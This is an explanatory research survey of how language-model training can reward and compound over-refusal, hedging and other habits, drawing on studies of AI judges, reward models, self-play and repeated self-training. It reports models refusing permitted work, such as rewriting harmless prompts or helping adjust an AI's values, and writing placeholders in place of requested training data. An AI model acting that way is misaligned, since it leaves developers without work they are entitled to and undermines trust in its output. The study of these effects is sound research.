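Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each reply's score rᵢ with those of a group of the model's replies to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

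Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers to the cook's question about boiled rice, and four of them add a paragraph on food poisoning. The judge gives those four 0.82 and the others 0.80. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the answers with the warning get an advantage (A) of +1 and the others −1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would give the same values. In practice, answers also differ in quality, which increases σ and reduces the effect of the warning. But those differences vary from prompt to prompt, while a judge that scores warnings slightly higher shifts training in the same direction every time.

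The choice of training prompts can also make refusing pay. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a classifier to label each prompt as harmful or harmless and each reply as a refusal or an answer. Part of the reward was +r for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and −r for the reverse. If a share h of the prompts is harmful, a model that refuses everything earns an average of

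$$r\,h - r\,(1-h) = r\,(2h-1)$$

A model that refuses everything gets the maximum reward if all the prompts are harmful. If half are harmless, it gets zero, while a model that always chooses correctly gets r. Liu and colleagues included harmless prompts for this reason. However, this calculation holds only if the classifier labels prompts correctly. If it labels a harmless prompt as harmful, the model loses reward for answering, so an over-cautious classifier trains the model to refuse harmless prompts.

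Even with a balanced mix, one version of the training produced severe over-refusal. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained without writing out its reasoning first, its compliance with harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks fell from 98.4 to 52.8 per cent. Its compliance with XSTest's safe prompts rose from 92.4 to 98.5 per cent, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. The full method, which added reasoning and some SFT, kept compliance with the jailbreak-like prompts at 93.6 per cent.

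### What human and AI judges prefer

The first well-known case of a model being rewarded for evasiveness involved human judges. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. The crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to give them. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

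Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, aimed for an assistant that would decline harmful requests but explain its objections. A model guided by written principles replaced the crowdworkers as the judge of harmlessness. The resulting assistant was less evasive, but with too much training on the AI feedback it became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to its replies.

More recent tests disagree about whether AI judges favour refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users did. He found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of real-time data, so the models were not simply more generous raters.

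Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found a less consistent pattern. They asked 480 people to rate five styles of reply, ranging from a flat refusal to full compliance. One style, "partial compliance", hedged by giving general information and staying deliberately vague. People liked full compliance best and partial compliance second. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4o and five reward models (models trained to score replies) score the same styles.

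The five reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles. For requests that sounded harmless, most preferred some form of compliance if the user's stated motive was benign, but shifted sharply towards refusals if it was malicious. For requests that sounded harmful, two of the five ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore push a new model towards or away from refusing.

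These results are compatible with Pasch's. A judge can rate refusals higher than people do and still score a good answer higher than a refusal, in which case training will favour the answer. The bias should matter most when the judge scores the two about equally. Neither study trained a model on the judges' scores, so neither shows how much of the bias a trained model would pick up. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that some rewards discourage hedging, though a model could respond by refusing outright instead of answering fully.

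Developers can score caution separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training on harmless prompts and averaging the scores of two judges, a general reward model and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini rates how severely each reply refuses, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that refuses even safe, related requests or scolds the user. Hedging gets a 2, so this reward can discourage hedging as well as flat refusals.

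Sometimes an AI judge gives no score. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt, on safety grounds, to use it to judge how heavily other models had moderated their replies. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task. This was an evaluation, but if a developer had the same problem in training and dropped the unscored prompts, the training data would lose sensitive material, much as it would with an over-cautious filter.

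### The goblin habit

The best-documented case of a rewarded habit growing across commercial releases involves metaphors rather than caution. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but didn't find it especially alarming. GPT-5.4 then brought a bigger increase, and the company looked for the cause.

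ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature replies higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

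That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to replies without it. OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If mentions had tripled from 3 to 9 per cent of replies with the prompt, for example, they might have gone from 0.04 to 0.12 per cent without it. Such a small change would be hard to notice in any one conversation, but ChatGPT produces so many replies that it would still affect a large number of them.

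OpenAI thinks the reuse of model outputs then reinforced the habit. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. Some of its replies became SFT data, which made the model even more likely to use them. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

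GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the company's changes to the reward and the data came too late to affect it.

This is good evidence that a habit can grow over several releases without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that reusing outputs caused the growth. The faulty reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began, and if so, it alone could explain some or all of the increase. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reward but without the creature words in its SFT data, and another with the words but without the reward. It reports no such test and doesn't say how many SFT examples were affected.

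Parts of this story could apply to caution. A reward for refusing harmful requests could affect replies to harmless ones, just as the Nerdy reward affected replies without the Nerdy prompt. Hedging is the closest parallel, because an unnecessary warning, like a mention of goblins, usually appears in an otherwise useful answer and can enter the next model's training data with it.

But nobody at OpenAI was trying to produce goblins, whereas developers want some caution, so they can't remove every reward for it. They would have to decide which warnings are justified, as OpenAI did with the frogs. However, developers have good reason to watch for over-refusal, and a reward for helpfulness works against it. OpenAI's training probably did little to discourage goblins until the company found the cause.

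### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

The creature words were visible to anyone reading the replies. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can also pass on a preference that appears nowhere in the text, as a teacher model can in subliminal learning. The students, two small models (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B), wrote lists of invented words or numbers. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the student's original model, given a preference for a certain animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student never saw anything the judge wrote.

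Each student trained for 80 steps with GRPO. A second copy trained in the same way under a judge that preferred a different animal. For elephants and tigers, let B be the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" when the student completes statements about its favourite animal. Kim and Choi measured transfer as

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

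where ΔB is the change in B over training. The subtraction removes changes that happen under both judges, such as learning the format of the lists.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. They excluded two because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed clear transfer after correcting for the number of tests, all in the direction of the judge's preference. In some of these 17, the lists contained only numbers.

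The effects were small. An S of 0.035, fairly typical of the successful combinations, means the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs by about 7 per cent between the two students. For 12 combinations, Kim and Choi also checked which animal the students named. The choice shifted in only two, which could easily be chance.

A further test showed that the judges' preferences caused the transfer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed about as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

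A judge that preferred an animal favored trivial features of the lists, giving higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or to larger or smaller numbers. This influenced the student only if learning to write those lists also happened to make the animal's name more likely. Other models gave higher scores to different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. In the combinations Kim and Choi tried, judges with 8 billion weights did no better, even when they came from the student's own family.

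Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but not with one that favoured cautious answers. At the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed clear transfer, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The students' implied choices between two descriptions of themselves shifted towards the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

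The hidden route therefore seems too weak and unpredictable to explain much over-refusal. It is especially unlikely to matter when the judge comes from another company, as Qwen3 32B did for Olmo 3. Transfer also depends on the scoring method. It survived in two combinations when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with rankings, so the order of the lists was enough to carry the preference. But many AI judges write a rating instead of reporting a probability, and a rating with only a few levels would produce ties and lose much of that order. Even without the hidden route, an over-cautious judge can pass on its caution by giving cautious replies higher scores.

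### Models that decline to write the data

A judge affects training by what it scores highly, while a model that writes training data can also affect it by refusing to write some. This happened in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where a single model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote harmful prompts to make them stealthier and harmless prompts to make them look suspicious, and the defender replied to them. The two roles shared weights, so safety training could affect both.

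Llama 3.1 8B refused to do the attacker's job in 1,144 of 4,527 sampled attempts, or 25.27 per cent. Three Qwen2.5 models refused at most 0.11 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's known tendency to over-refuse. A version of Llama that had most of its refusals removed before training refused 7.21 per cent of the time. They also put the chance of the problem at under 10 per cent across saved versions of the model, but don't explain how this fits with the 25.27 per cent figure.

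Some of the refusals made little sense. One version of the model declined to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, on the grounds that it could not give a historically inaccurate response. Losing harmless prompts could make the defender more cautious. Liu and colleagues planned for the attacker to rewrite half the prompts. If the attacker refused a quarter of those, the defender would lose about an eighth of its intended training prompts.

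It is unclear whether the refusals made the defender more cautious. Liu and colleagues compared two saved versions of a Llama model on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The defender complied with 80.8 per cent of them in the version whose attacker had begun refusing, and with 84.4 per cent in the version whose attacker had not. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the usual variation between saved versions.

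Models may be even more reluctant when a developer openly asks for help changing an AI's values. One evaluation, which its author describes as a one-day project, sent such requests to models from several companies. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 usually refused to help with large changes, while models from other developers mostly agreed. The test was very rough, with three prompt templates for each kind of change and one reply per prompt. The Claude models also refused some of the control requests, so the odd wording of the prompts explains part of the result.

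The refusals were inconsistent as well. Claude models did not refuse to write a script that would generate training examples of an assistant accepting modification and shutdown. When asked for data to train an AI that never refuses, models from other companies often agreed but wrote placeholders instead of the harmful examples. This could be worse for a developer than a refusal, because they might train on the data before noticing the placeholders.

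Missing data can make the next model either more or less cautious. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 harmless but alarming prompts with helpful answers. If the model declines to write 300 of the helpful answers, refusals make up 59 per cent of the data instead of 50. If it declines to write 300 of the harmful prompts, refusals make up 41 per cent.

Most developers today could avoid such shortages by switching to another model, as Cui and colleagues did for OR-Bench. Models may also be more willing to help reduce over-refusal than to help train an AI that never refuses, because the request is much milder. The evaluation's author does not consider such refusals a problem yet and thinks they would be fairly easy to prevent, but worries about a future in which AI systems do most AI research and developers have no other suitable model when one refuses.

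## When a repeated training loop amplifies a habit

Over-refusal compounds only if training amplifies it faster than data from other sources dilutes it. Several theories describe when that happens, but researchers developed them for image labels, human languages and generated images, so applying them to refusal is an inference.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration. A developer trains each new model partly on replies from the one before. Let r be the share of harmless prompts that the current model refuses, λ the share of the training data that it writes, h the over-refusal rate in the remaining data, and g the factor by which training magnifies the rate in its data. The next model's rate is

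$$r_{\text{next}} = g\,[\lambda r + (1-\lambda)h]$$

If gλ is below 1, the rate settles at

$$r^* = \frac{g(1-\lambda)h}{1-g\lambda}$$

If gλ is above 1, the rate grows until the model refuses nearly everything and there is no room for more.

Suppose h is 1 per cent, half the data comes from the previous model, and the first model also refuses 1 per cent of harmless prompts. With g = 1.2, the next three models refuse 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 per cent, and the rate settles at 1.5 per cent. With g = 2.2, they refuse 2.2, 3.5 and 5.0 per cent, and if g never changed, the rate would reach 100 per cent in the 24th round. The refusal rate rises three times in a row in both cases, so a short run of increases can't show that a habit will keep growing.

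The share of data written by the previous model matters as much as g. With g = 1.2, the rate stays bounded if that share is below five-sixths.

A realistic value of g is hard to estimate. Perfect imitation would make it 1. The ratios König and colleagues measured were all below 1, but they were for weakened refusals.

The model keeps g constant, but a real g would change as refusals became more common, and it would differ between a question about slug poison and one about hurricanes. Developers may also change the data between releases. The model's biggest omission is that training an AI system on correct refusals can also make it refuse harmless prompts. If this added 2 percentage points in every generation, the first example would settle at 6.5 per cent instead of 1.5. Without any data from earlier models, the same training would give 3.2 per cent.

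### Small errors and the likeliest reply

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, treat the magnification as an added error instead of a factor. In their set-up, each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model to a growing dataset, and a new model trains on all of it. They assume that the average bias in a model's outputs never differs from the average in its training data by more than δ, and that this error doesn't grow as the dataset does. The bias can then never drift further from the original human level than

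$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

where λ is the model's share of each round's new data. If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when λ is a half and 5 points when it is four-fifths, however many rounds follow.

This limit does not rule out the runaway case above, because δ has to cover every possible dataset, including one where refusals are already common. With g = 2.2, a model trained on data with a 45 per cent refusal rate would refuse 99 per cent of the time, an error of 54 points. The limit is then 108 points, which rules out nothing. A developer who measured the error when over-refusal was at 1 per cent would therefore learn little about what might happen at 20 per cent.

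The size of the error depends on how the developer draws outputs from the model. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in healthcare, where two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the pictures look the same for both. If the model gives each photograph its most likely label, it labels every woman a nurse, and the next dataset has too many nurses. Labeling at random, in the proportions the model learned, keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds.

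Refusals could polarise in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 10 out of 100 harmless prompts 60 per cent of the time and the other 90 prompts 5 per cent of the time. Its over-refusal rate is 10.5 per cent. If the developer records only the more likely response to each prompt, a student that copies the data will always refuse the first 10 and never refuse the rest. The student's over-refusal rate is 10 per cent, almost the same as before, even though it never answers 10 harmless prompts that the original model answered 40 per cent of the time.

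Taori and Hashimoto saw a similar contrast when they repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own sentence completions. Random sampling kept the traits they measured fairly stable, while searching for the most likely text made toxic completions rarer and more than doubled the number of quotation marks.

### Iterated learning

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change. Each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved the central result in 2007, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) recount in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. If every learner starts with the same prior (its beliefs before seeing any examples) and updates it by Bayes' rule, the chain of learners moves towards that prior.

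In a hypothetical case, a model follows one of two rules for harmless prompts that look alarming. Under the cautious rule it refuses 80 per cent of them, and under the lenient rule it refuses 20 per cent. Each new model starts by giving the cautious rule a 30 per cent chance of being right. It sees one reply from its predecessor, updates that estimate, and picks a rule at random using the updated chances. A refusal raises the cautious rule's chance to 63 per cent, and an answer lowers it to 10 per cent.

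If the first model is cautious, the second has a 52 per cent chance of being cautious too. The chance falls to 37 per cent for the third model and 32 per cent for the fourth, and settles at 30 per cent. With more replies per generation, it would take longer to reach 30 per cent but would still settle there. It would also settle at 30 per cent if the first model were lenient, so over-refusal would grow in that case even though nobody had rewarded it.

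Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, reach a more worrying conclusion by assuming that each learner picks the single most probable rule, rather than choosing one at random, and writes all its examples from it. They argue that the chain then ends up with complete confidence in a rule at a peak of the prior, so a slight initial leaning can become a fixed habit. Filtering between generations can change the outcome by excluding some rules. The examples can also counteract the prior. When Ren and colleagues put a bias in the instructions for a reasoning puzzle, it took over more easily if the examples gave only weak evidence against it.

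The shape of the prior matters too. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a version by Reali and Griffiths in which one number in the prior determines whether learners expect people to use one variant consistently or to mix several. If language models have a prior that favours consistency, later generations could drift towards always or never refusing a kind of prompt that one generation refuses half the time, and which one might depend on chance.

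The closest thing a language model has to a prior is its weights at the start of each generation's training. Base models rarely refuse harmless prompts, so restarting each generation from one should reduce over-refusal. If a developer instead continues training from the previous generation's weights, each model starts with its predecessor's habits, and the generations no longer share a prior. The prior also changes if each new base model is trained on more chatbot refusals than the last.

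It is also uncertain how well the mathematics fits. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. Guo and colleagues describe their use of the theory as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

### Model collapse and keeping the original data

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained indiscriminately on earlier models' outputs lose the rare parts of the original data. Chance alone can cause this. If a teacher model refuses 1 per cent of a certain kind of prompt and the student is trained on 100 of its replies to such prompts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is a refusal. If none is, later imitation can't bring the habit back.

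Common settings for generating text speed up the loss. Guo and colleagues used one that samples only from the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95 per cent. If a model starts 97 per cent of its replies with "Sure" and the other 3 per cent with "Sorry", this setting removes every refusal.

Guo and colleagues ran ten generations of such training with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on up to 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. By the end, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions in Llama 2's writing kept 32 per cent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Randomly discarding 30 per cent of the passages in each round didn't help, but keeping the 70 per cent that scored best on tests of content and coherence preserved much more of the text's systematic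 structure.

On this evidence, occasional refusals of everyday requests should disappear fairly quickly. But if a model refuses nearly every question on a topic such as poisons, helpful answers are the rare replies, and collapse would remove them instead. Stock warnings should survive because they are common.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can mitigate collapse by adding each generation's outputs to the existing data instead of replacing it. In the simple model, this slows the growth of over-refusal but does not stop it. Suppose the original data has an over-refusal rate of 1 per cent, g is 1.2, and every model contributes as much text as the original dataset. If each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, the tenth refuses 6.2 per cent of harmless prompts. If all the data accumulates, the tenth refuses 1.7 per cent and the hundredth 2.7 per cent.

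Preventing model collapse may not stop a bias from growing. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes repeatedly training GPT-2 on US political news. The model's political slant kept increasing when data accumulated across rounds, even when the team had collapse under control. GPT-2 is old and very small, but the result is consistent with loss of variety and growth of bias being separate effects, since a dataset can keep its rare material while its average shifts.

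### When someone picks the outputs

A habit can also grow when every student copies its data perfectly, if someone chooses which outputs go into that data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop modelled on image services that offer a user several pictures and save the favourite. The current model produces K outputs, and the picker chooses one with probability

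$$P(\text{pick } x_i) = \frac{e^{R(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(x_j)}}$$

where R measures how much the picker likes an output. The next model trains on the chosen outputs without seeing the scores or the rejects. If it trains on nothing else, the average reward rises to the highest level available in the first model's outputs, and everything less popular disappears.

Even a weak preference for refusals can make them much more common over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a judge sees pairs of replies to harmless prompts and, when one refuses and the other answers, picks the refusal 55 per cent of the time. If a model that starts by refusing 10 per cent of prompts is trained on the chosen replies each round, its refusal rate rises to 10.9 per cent in the next round, 23 per cent after ten rounds, and more than half in the 23rd. Growth is fastest when refusals and answers are about equally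 common, because pairs then most often contain one of each.

Enough original data puts a ceiling on this growth. Selection can make an output at most K times as likely in one round. When the chosen outputs make up a share λ of the data and Kλ is below 1, the bounds that Ferbach and colleagues derive imply that no output can ever become more than

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-K\lambda}$$

times as likely as it was in the original data. With four outputs to choose from and λ = 0.2, that is a factor of four, so an over-refusal rate of 1 per cent could rise to 4 at most. The condition is the same as gλ < 1 in the simple model, with g at the largest value that selection allows. At λ = 0.25 the guarantee disappears, though the rate might still settle.

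A trait can spread even if the selection process doesn't favour it directly. When Ferbach and colleagues selected generated pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised them, some categories crowded out others, although the selection took no account of category. By analogy, selecting responses for a polite or confident tone could end up promoting refusals. Mixing in real pictures kept the categories roughly even in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, but in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model from malicious selection.

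All this assumes that one model learns from its own outputs and that the picker's taste never changes. Commercial models also learn from one another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show that this can reverse the effect of selection. They trained two image generators in a loop, one with a preference for warm colours and the other for cool. Raising the share of selected pictures in the first model's data from 50 to 60 per cent made its output warmer when 30 per cent or less of its synthetic data came from the other model. When the other model supplied a larger share, the same increase made the first model's output less warm, because more of the selected pictures had been chosen for cool colours.

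A developer trying to reduce over-refusal could run into the same problem by adding more "high-quality" replies chosen by another company's cautious judge. But the interaction between the models could also keep one developer's cautious selection from compounding as it would in a closed loop. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pair stabilizes if both models train on enough real data, and that its distance from a system trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share. Their proof assumes smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions, which large neural networks don't have, though the image models in their experiments also stabilized.

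### Where the theories disagree about refusal

Suppose a model refuses one kind of harmless prompt 20 per cent of the time. If its successors imitate a large random sample of its replies, the rate should stay near 20 per cent. If the developer collects only the most likely reply to each prompt, refusals could vanish in one generation. Iterated learning predicts a gradual fall if each generation restarts from a base model that rarely refuses, while selection by a judge that scores cautious replies higher raises the rate every generation. If the model had started at 60 per cent, collecting the most likely replies would have pushed the rate towards 100 per cent instead of zero, but in the other three cases it would still stay steady, fall and rise respectively.

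The theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the starting weights and how replies are chosen, and a real pipeline combines several of these conditions. If the text-generation settings removed a tenth of refusals in each round and a judge's preference then raised the remainder by a tenth, refusals would fall by 1% per round and the habit would slowly fade. If the judge favored refusals slightly more strongly, the habit would grow. Differences too small to notice in one generation could therefore decide the long-run outcome.

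Imitation alone doesn't push a model in any particular direction, so over-refusal most likely grows steadily only if selection favours it or the starting weights are already biased towards it. Commercial training probably selects against flat refusals of clearly harmless requests, as most of Zheng and colleagues' reward models did. It may select less strongly against hedging. Ren and colleagues found that replies grew longer over repeated rounds of DPO with an AI judge, although telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. A judge that favours longer answers could easily prefer an answer with an unnecessary warning to the same answer without one.

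## Experiments that train models on their own outputs

Several teams have repeatedly trained language models on their own outputs to see whether traits such as political slant, gender stereotypes and superstition grew. None of these experiments measured over-refusal. In the study with the widest range of traits, most persisted or faded, but three other studies found biases that grew.

### Seven traits and a line of successors

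Roe and colleagues gave each starting model one of seven traits: a mystical tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, misalignment (taught through reckless financial advice), and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. Their basic loop for chat models has four steps.

1. Fine-tune an ordinary chat model on a small set of replies that show the trait. Another model wrote these replies. The result is the seeded model.
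2. Have the seeded model answer open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original chat model on those answers and nothing else.
4. Have the new model answer questions, train another fresh copy on its answers, and repeat.

Each round starts from the original weights, so a trait can pass to the next model only through the training text. A second version of the loop trains models on free-form documents instead of chat replies, to imitate pre-training on web pages that earlier models wrote. A third version uses direct preference optimization (DPO).

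After each round, the new model answered 12 test questions for its trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100. A run counts as amplification if any score from the fourth round on is at least 15 points above the seeded model's, even if the trait later fades. The 15-point margin is meant to exclude noise in the grading.

The NVIDIA trait is fairly close to over-refusal, which was not among the seven traits. Roe and colleagues thought a view about one company was too narrow to survive many rounds, so they had the judge score general cautiousness instead. One test question is whether a lunch left in a hot car is still safe to eat, which is similar to the cook's question about boiled rice. A model that answers such questions too cautiously is hedging, or close to it.

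Hopelessness is also related to over-caution. In one example, a hopeless model declines to suggest a morning routine because it would only offer "something impractical or wrong". This resembles the "incompetent refusals" that Kissane and colleagues saw in LLaMA 1, though the judge scored despair, not whether the user got an answer.

### When each model only imitates the last

Imitation rarely made a trait stronger. In the document version, 12 of 270 runs (about 4 per cent) met the test for amplification. Roe and colleagues tried only three traits with documents. Cautiousness accounted for five of the 12 runs, bliss for five and misalignment for two. In chat training, cautiousness showed no sustained growth.

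The few increases depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in a small Qwen3 chat model when the team seeded it with 24 examples and collected 30 or 40 answers in each round. With 26 seed examples, the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger datasets gave steadier results, but traits persisted rather than grew. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly level, and in one set of runs it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Roe and colleagues call this kind of training "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it changes little.

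A habit that lasts for 20 rounds without being reintroduced is still a problem, even if it doesn't get worse. If over-refusal behaved like this, a developer who trained each model on its predecessor's answers would keep the original rate indefinitely.

Roe and colleagues also tried to repeat the increases they had seen in chat training. When they kept the same seeded model and changed only the random seeds of the later rounds, 43 of 170 attempts showed amplification. When they retrained the seeded model as well, only one of 170 did. The second figure probably understates how often amplification occurs, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples could move a model from barely hopeless to clearly hopeless, so a slightly unlucky training run left later rounds with nothing to amplify.

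Hopelessness was by far the most repeatable trait. It grew again in 20 of 30 attempts with the original seeded model, compared with five of 40 for sycophancy and none of 20 for superstition. This is a little worrying because hopelessness resembles incompetent refusal. But the affected models soon became useless. Llama 3.3 70B eventually just repeated "I'm sorry", and the smaller Qwen3 model often just echoed the question.

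Most of the other increases under imitation also damaged the model. The most superstitious model replied almost entirely in lucky emojis. A developer would notice such a model long before releasing it, so Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a partial safeguard against runaway traits. It may protect less well against over-refusal, because flat refusals are already short and repetitive, and a model could refuse far too many questions while remaining coherent.

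### When each round builds on the last

DPO gave very different results. In this version, the preferred reply in each pair came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model, and training continued from the newest model's weights. Roe and colleagues designed this setup to mimic a developer repeatedly updating a chatbot on feedback from users who like its recent style.

For a prompt x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, DPO minimises

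$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. In the continual version, the reference is the latest model from the previous round. The expression in square brackets therefore starts at zero in every round, however far earlier rounds have moved the model, and nothing keeps the model close to the original.

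In an invented example, a model hedges on 5 per cent of harmless questions, and one round of this training triples the odds of hedging. If each round continues from the last, the next four models hedge on 14, 32, 59 and 81 per cent. If each round restarts from the original model and has the same effect, all four hedge on 14 per cent. The experiments showed a similar contrast between the two methods.

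With continual training, bliss and superstition grew in Qwen3-4B across a wide range of settings and eventually became extreme in some models. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The early models scored about the same as the original, so testing the first update or two would have given little warning.

The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights. Roe and colleagues found one exception, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, but its scores stopped rising after the second round.

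Continuing from old weights didn't cause growth by itself, however. The team also ran the document version without restarts and found no clear amplification. In chat training on hopelessness, restarting and continuing gave a similar mix of growth and collapse. Reliable growth required both continuing from old weights and training the model to prefer the newest model's replies. Superstition still grew when the rejected replies came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model, a setup closer to how a developer might compare recent versions.

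Continual DPO also damaged the text less. Coherence scores usually stayed fairly high, though sentences became much shorter. The variety of plausible next words rose at first, so a developer looking for repetitive output might have missed the change.

Because DPO trains on the difference between two replies, this loop would increase over-refusal only if the newer model refused more than the one it was compared with. That seems unlikely if users choose the preferred replies, because most people dislike having a harmless question refused. Users might choose replies with careful-sounding warnings more often than refusals. Roe and colleagues advise developers who continually update their models to watch for unwanted traits that may earn high ratings, such as excessive hedging. They never trained a model to hedge, so their experiments don't show whether hedging would increase.

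All of these experiments were small. Most rounds used tens or hundreds of examples, every prompt was a single question, and the models came from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The document version stands in for pre-training, which uses far more text. Roe and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at the scale and variety of commercial training. They also collected each round's training answers with open-ended prompts that let many traits appear, which they think made amplification more likely.

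### Biases that grew through imitation

In Holistic AI's experiment with GPT-2, political bias grew without any preference training. The team trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then produced an artificial version of each article by predicting the 64 tokens that followed each 64-token passage. The team trained the next generation on these artificial articles and repeated the process for ten generations.

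A classifier labelled 53.7 per cent of the first trained model's articles as right-leaning. The share rose to 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centre-leaning articles stayed at about 35 per cent, so left-leaning ones must have nearly disappeared. They were scarce from the start, because GPT-2 leaned to the right and centre before the team trained it on any news. When the team started with only centre-leaning articles, the model became more centre-leaning instead.

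The paper's findings on remedies changed between versions. In October 2024 Holistic AI reported that preserving or accumulating earlier data effectively limited the growing bias. In the later version, preservation worked when the first dataset was balanced but failed when it contained only centre-leaning articles.

Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than GPT-2 (2019), behaved similarly. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained it on 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, then for three more rounds on its own continuations of news stories. "Performative" means a model's performance affects who keeps using it, and so what data the developer collects next. The team simulated this by steadily reducing the share of left-leaning prompts, as if left-leaning readers were giving up on the model.

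That reduction alone could raise the right-leaning share, so the team ran a second series with the same changing mix but with human-written articles in place of the model's text. Right-leaning output rose from 55.9 per cent to 59.8 per cent with human text and to 71.4 per cent with the model's own, so most of the increase came from training on model text. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have seen little wrong.

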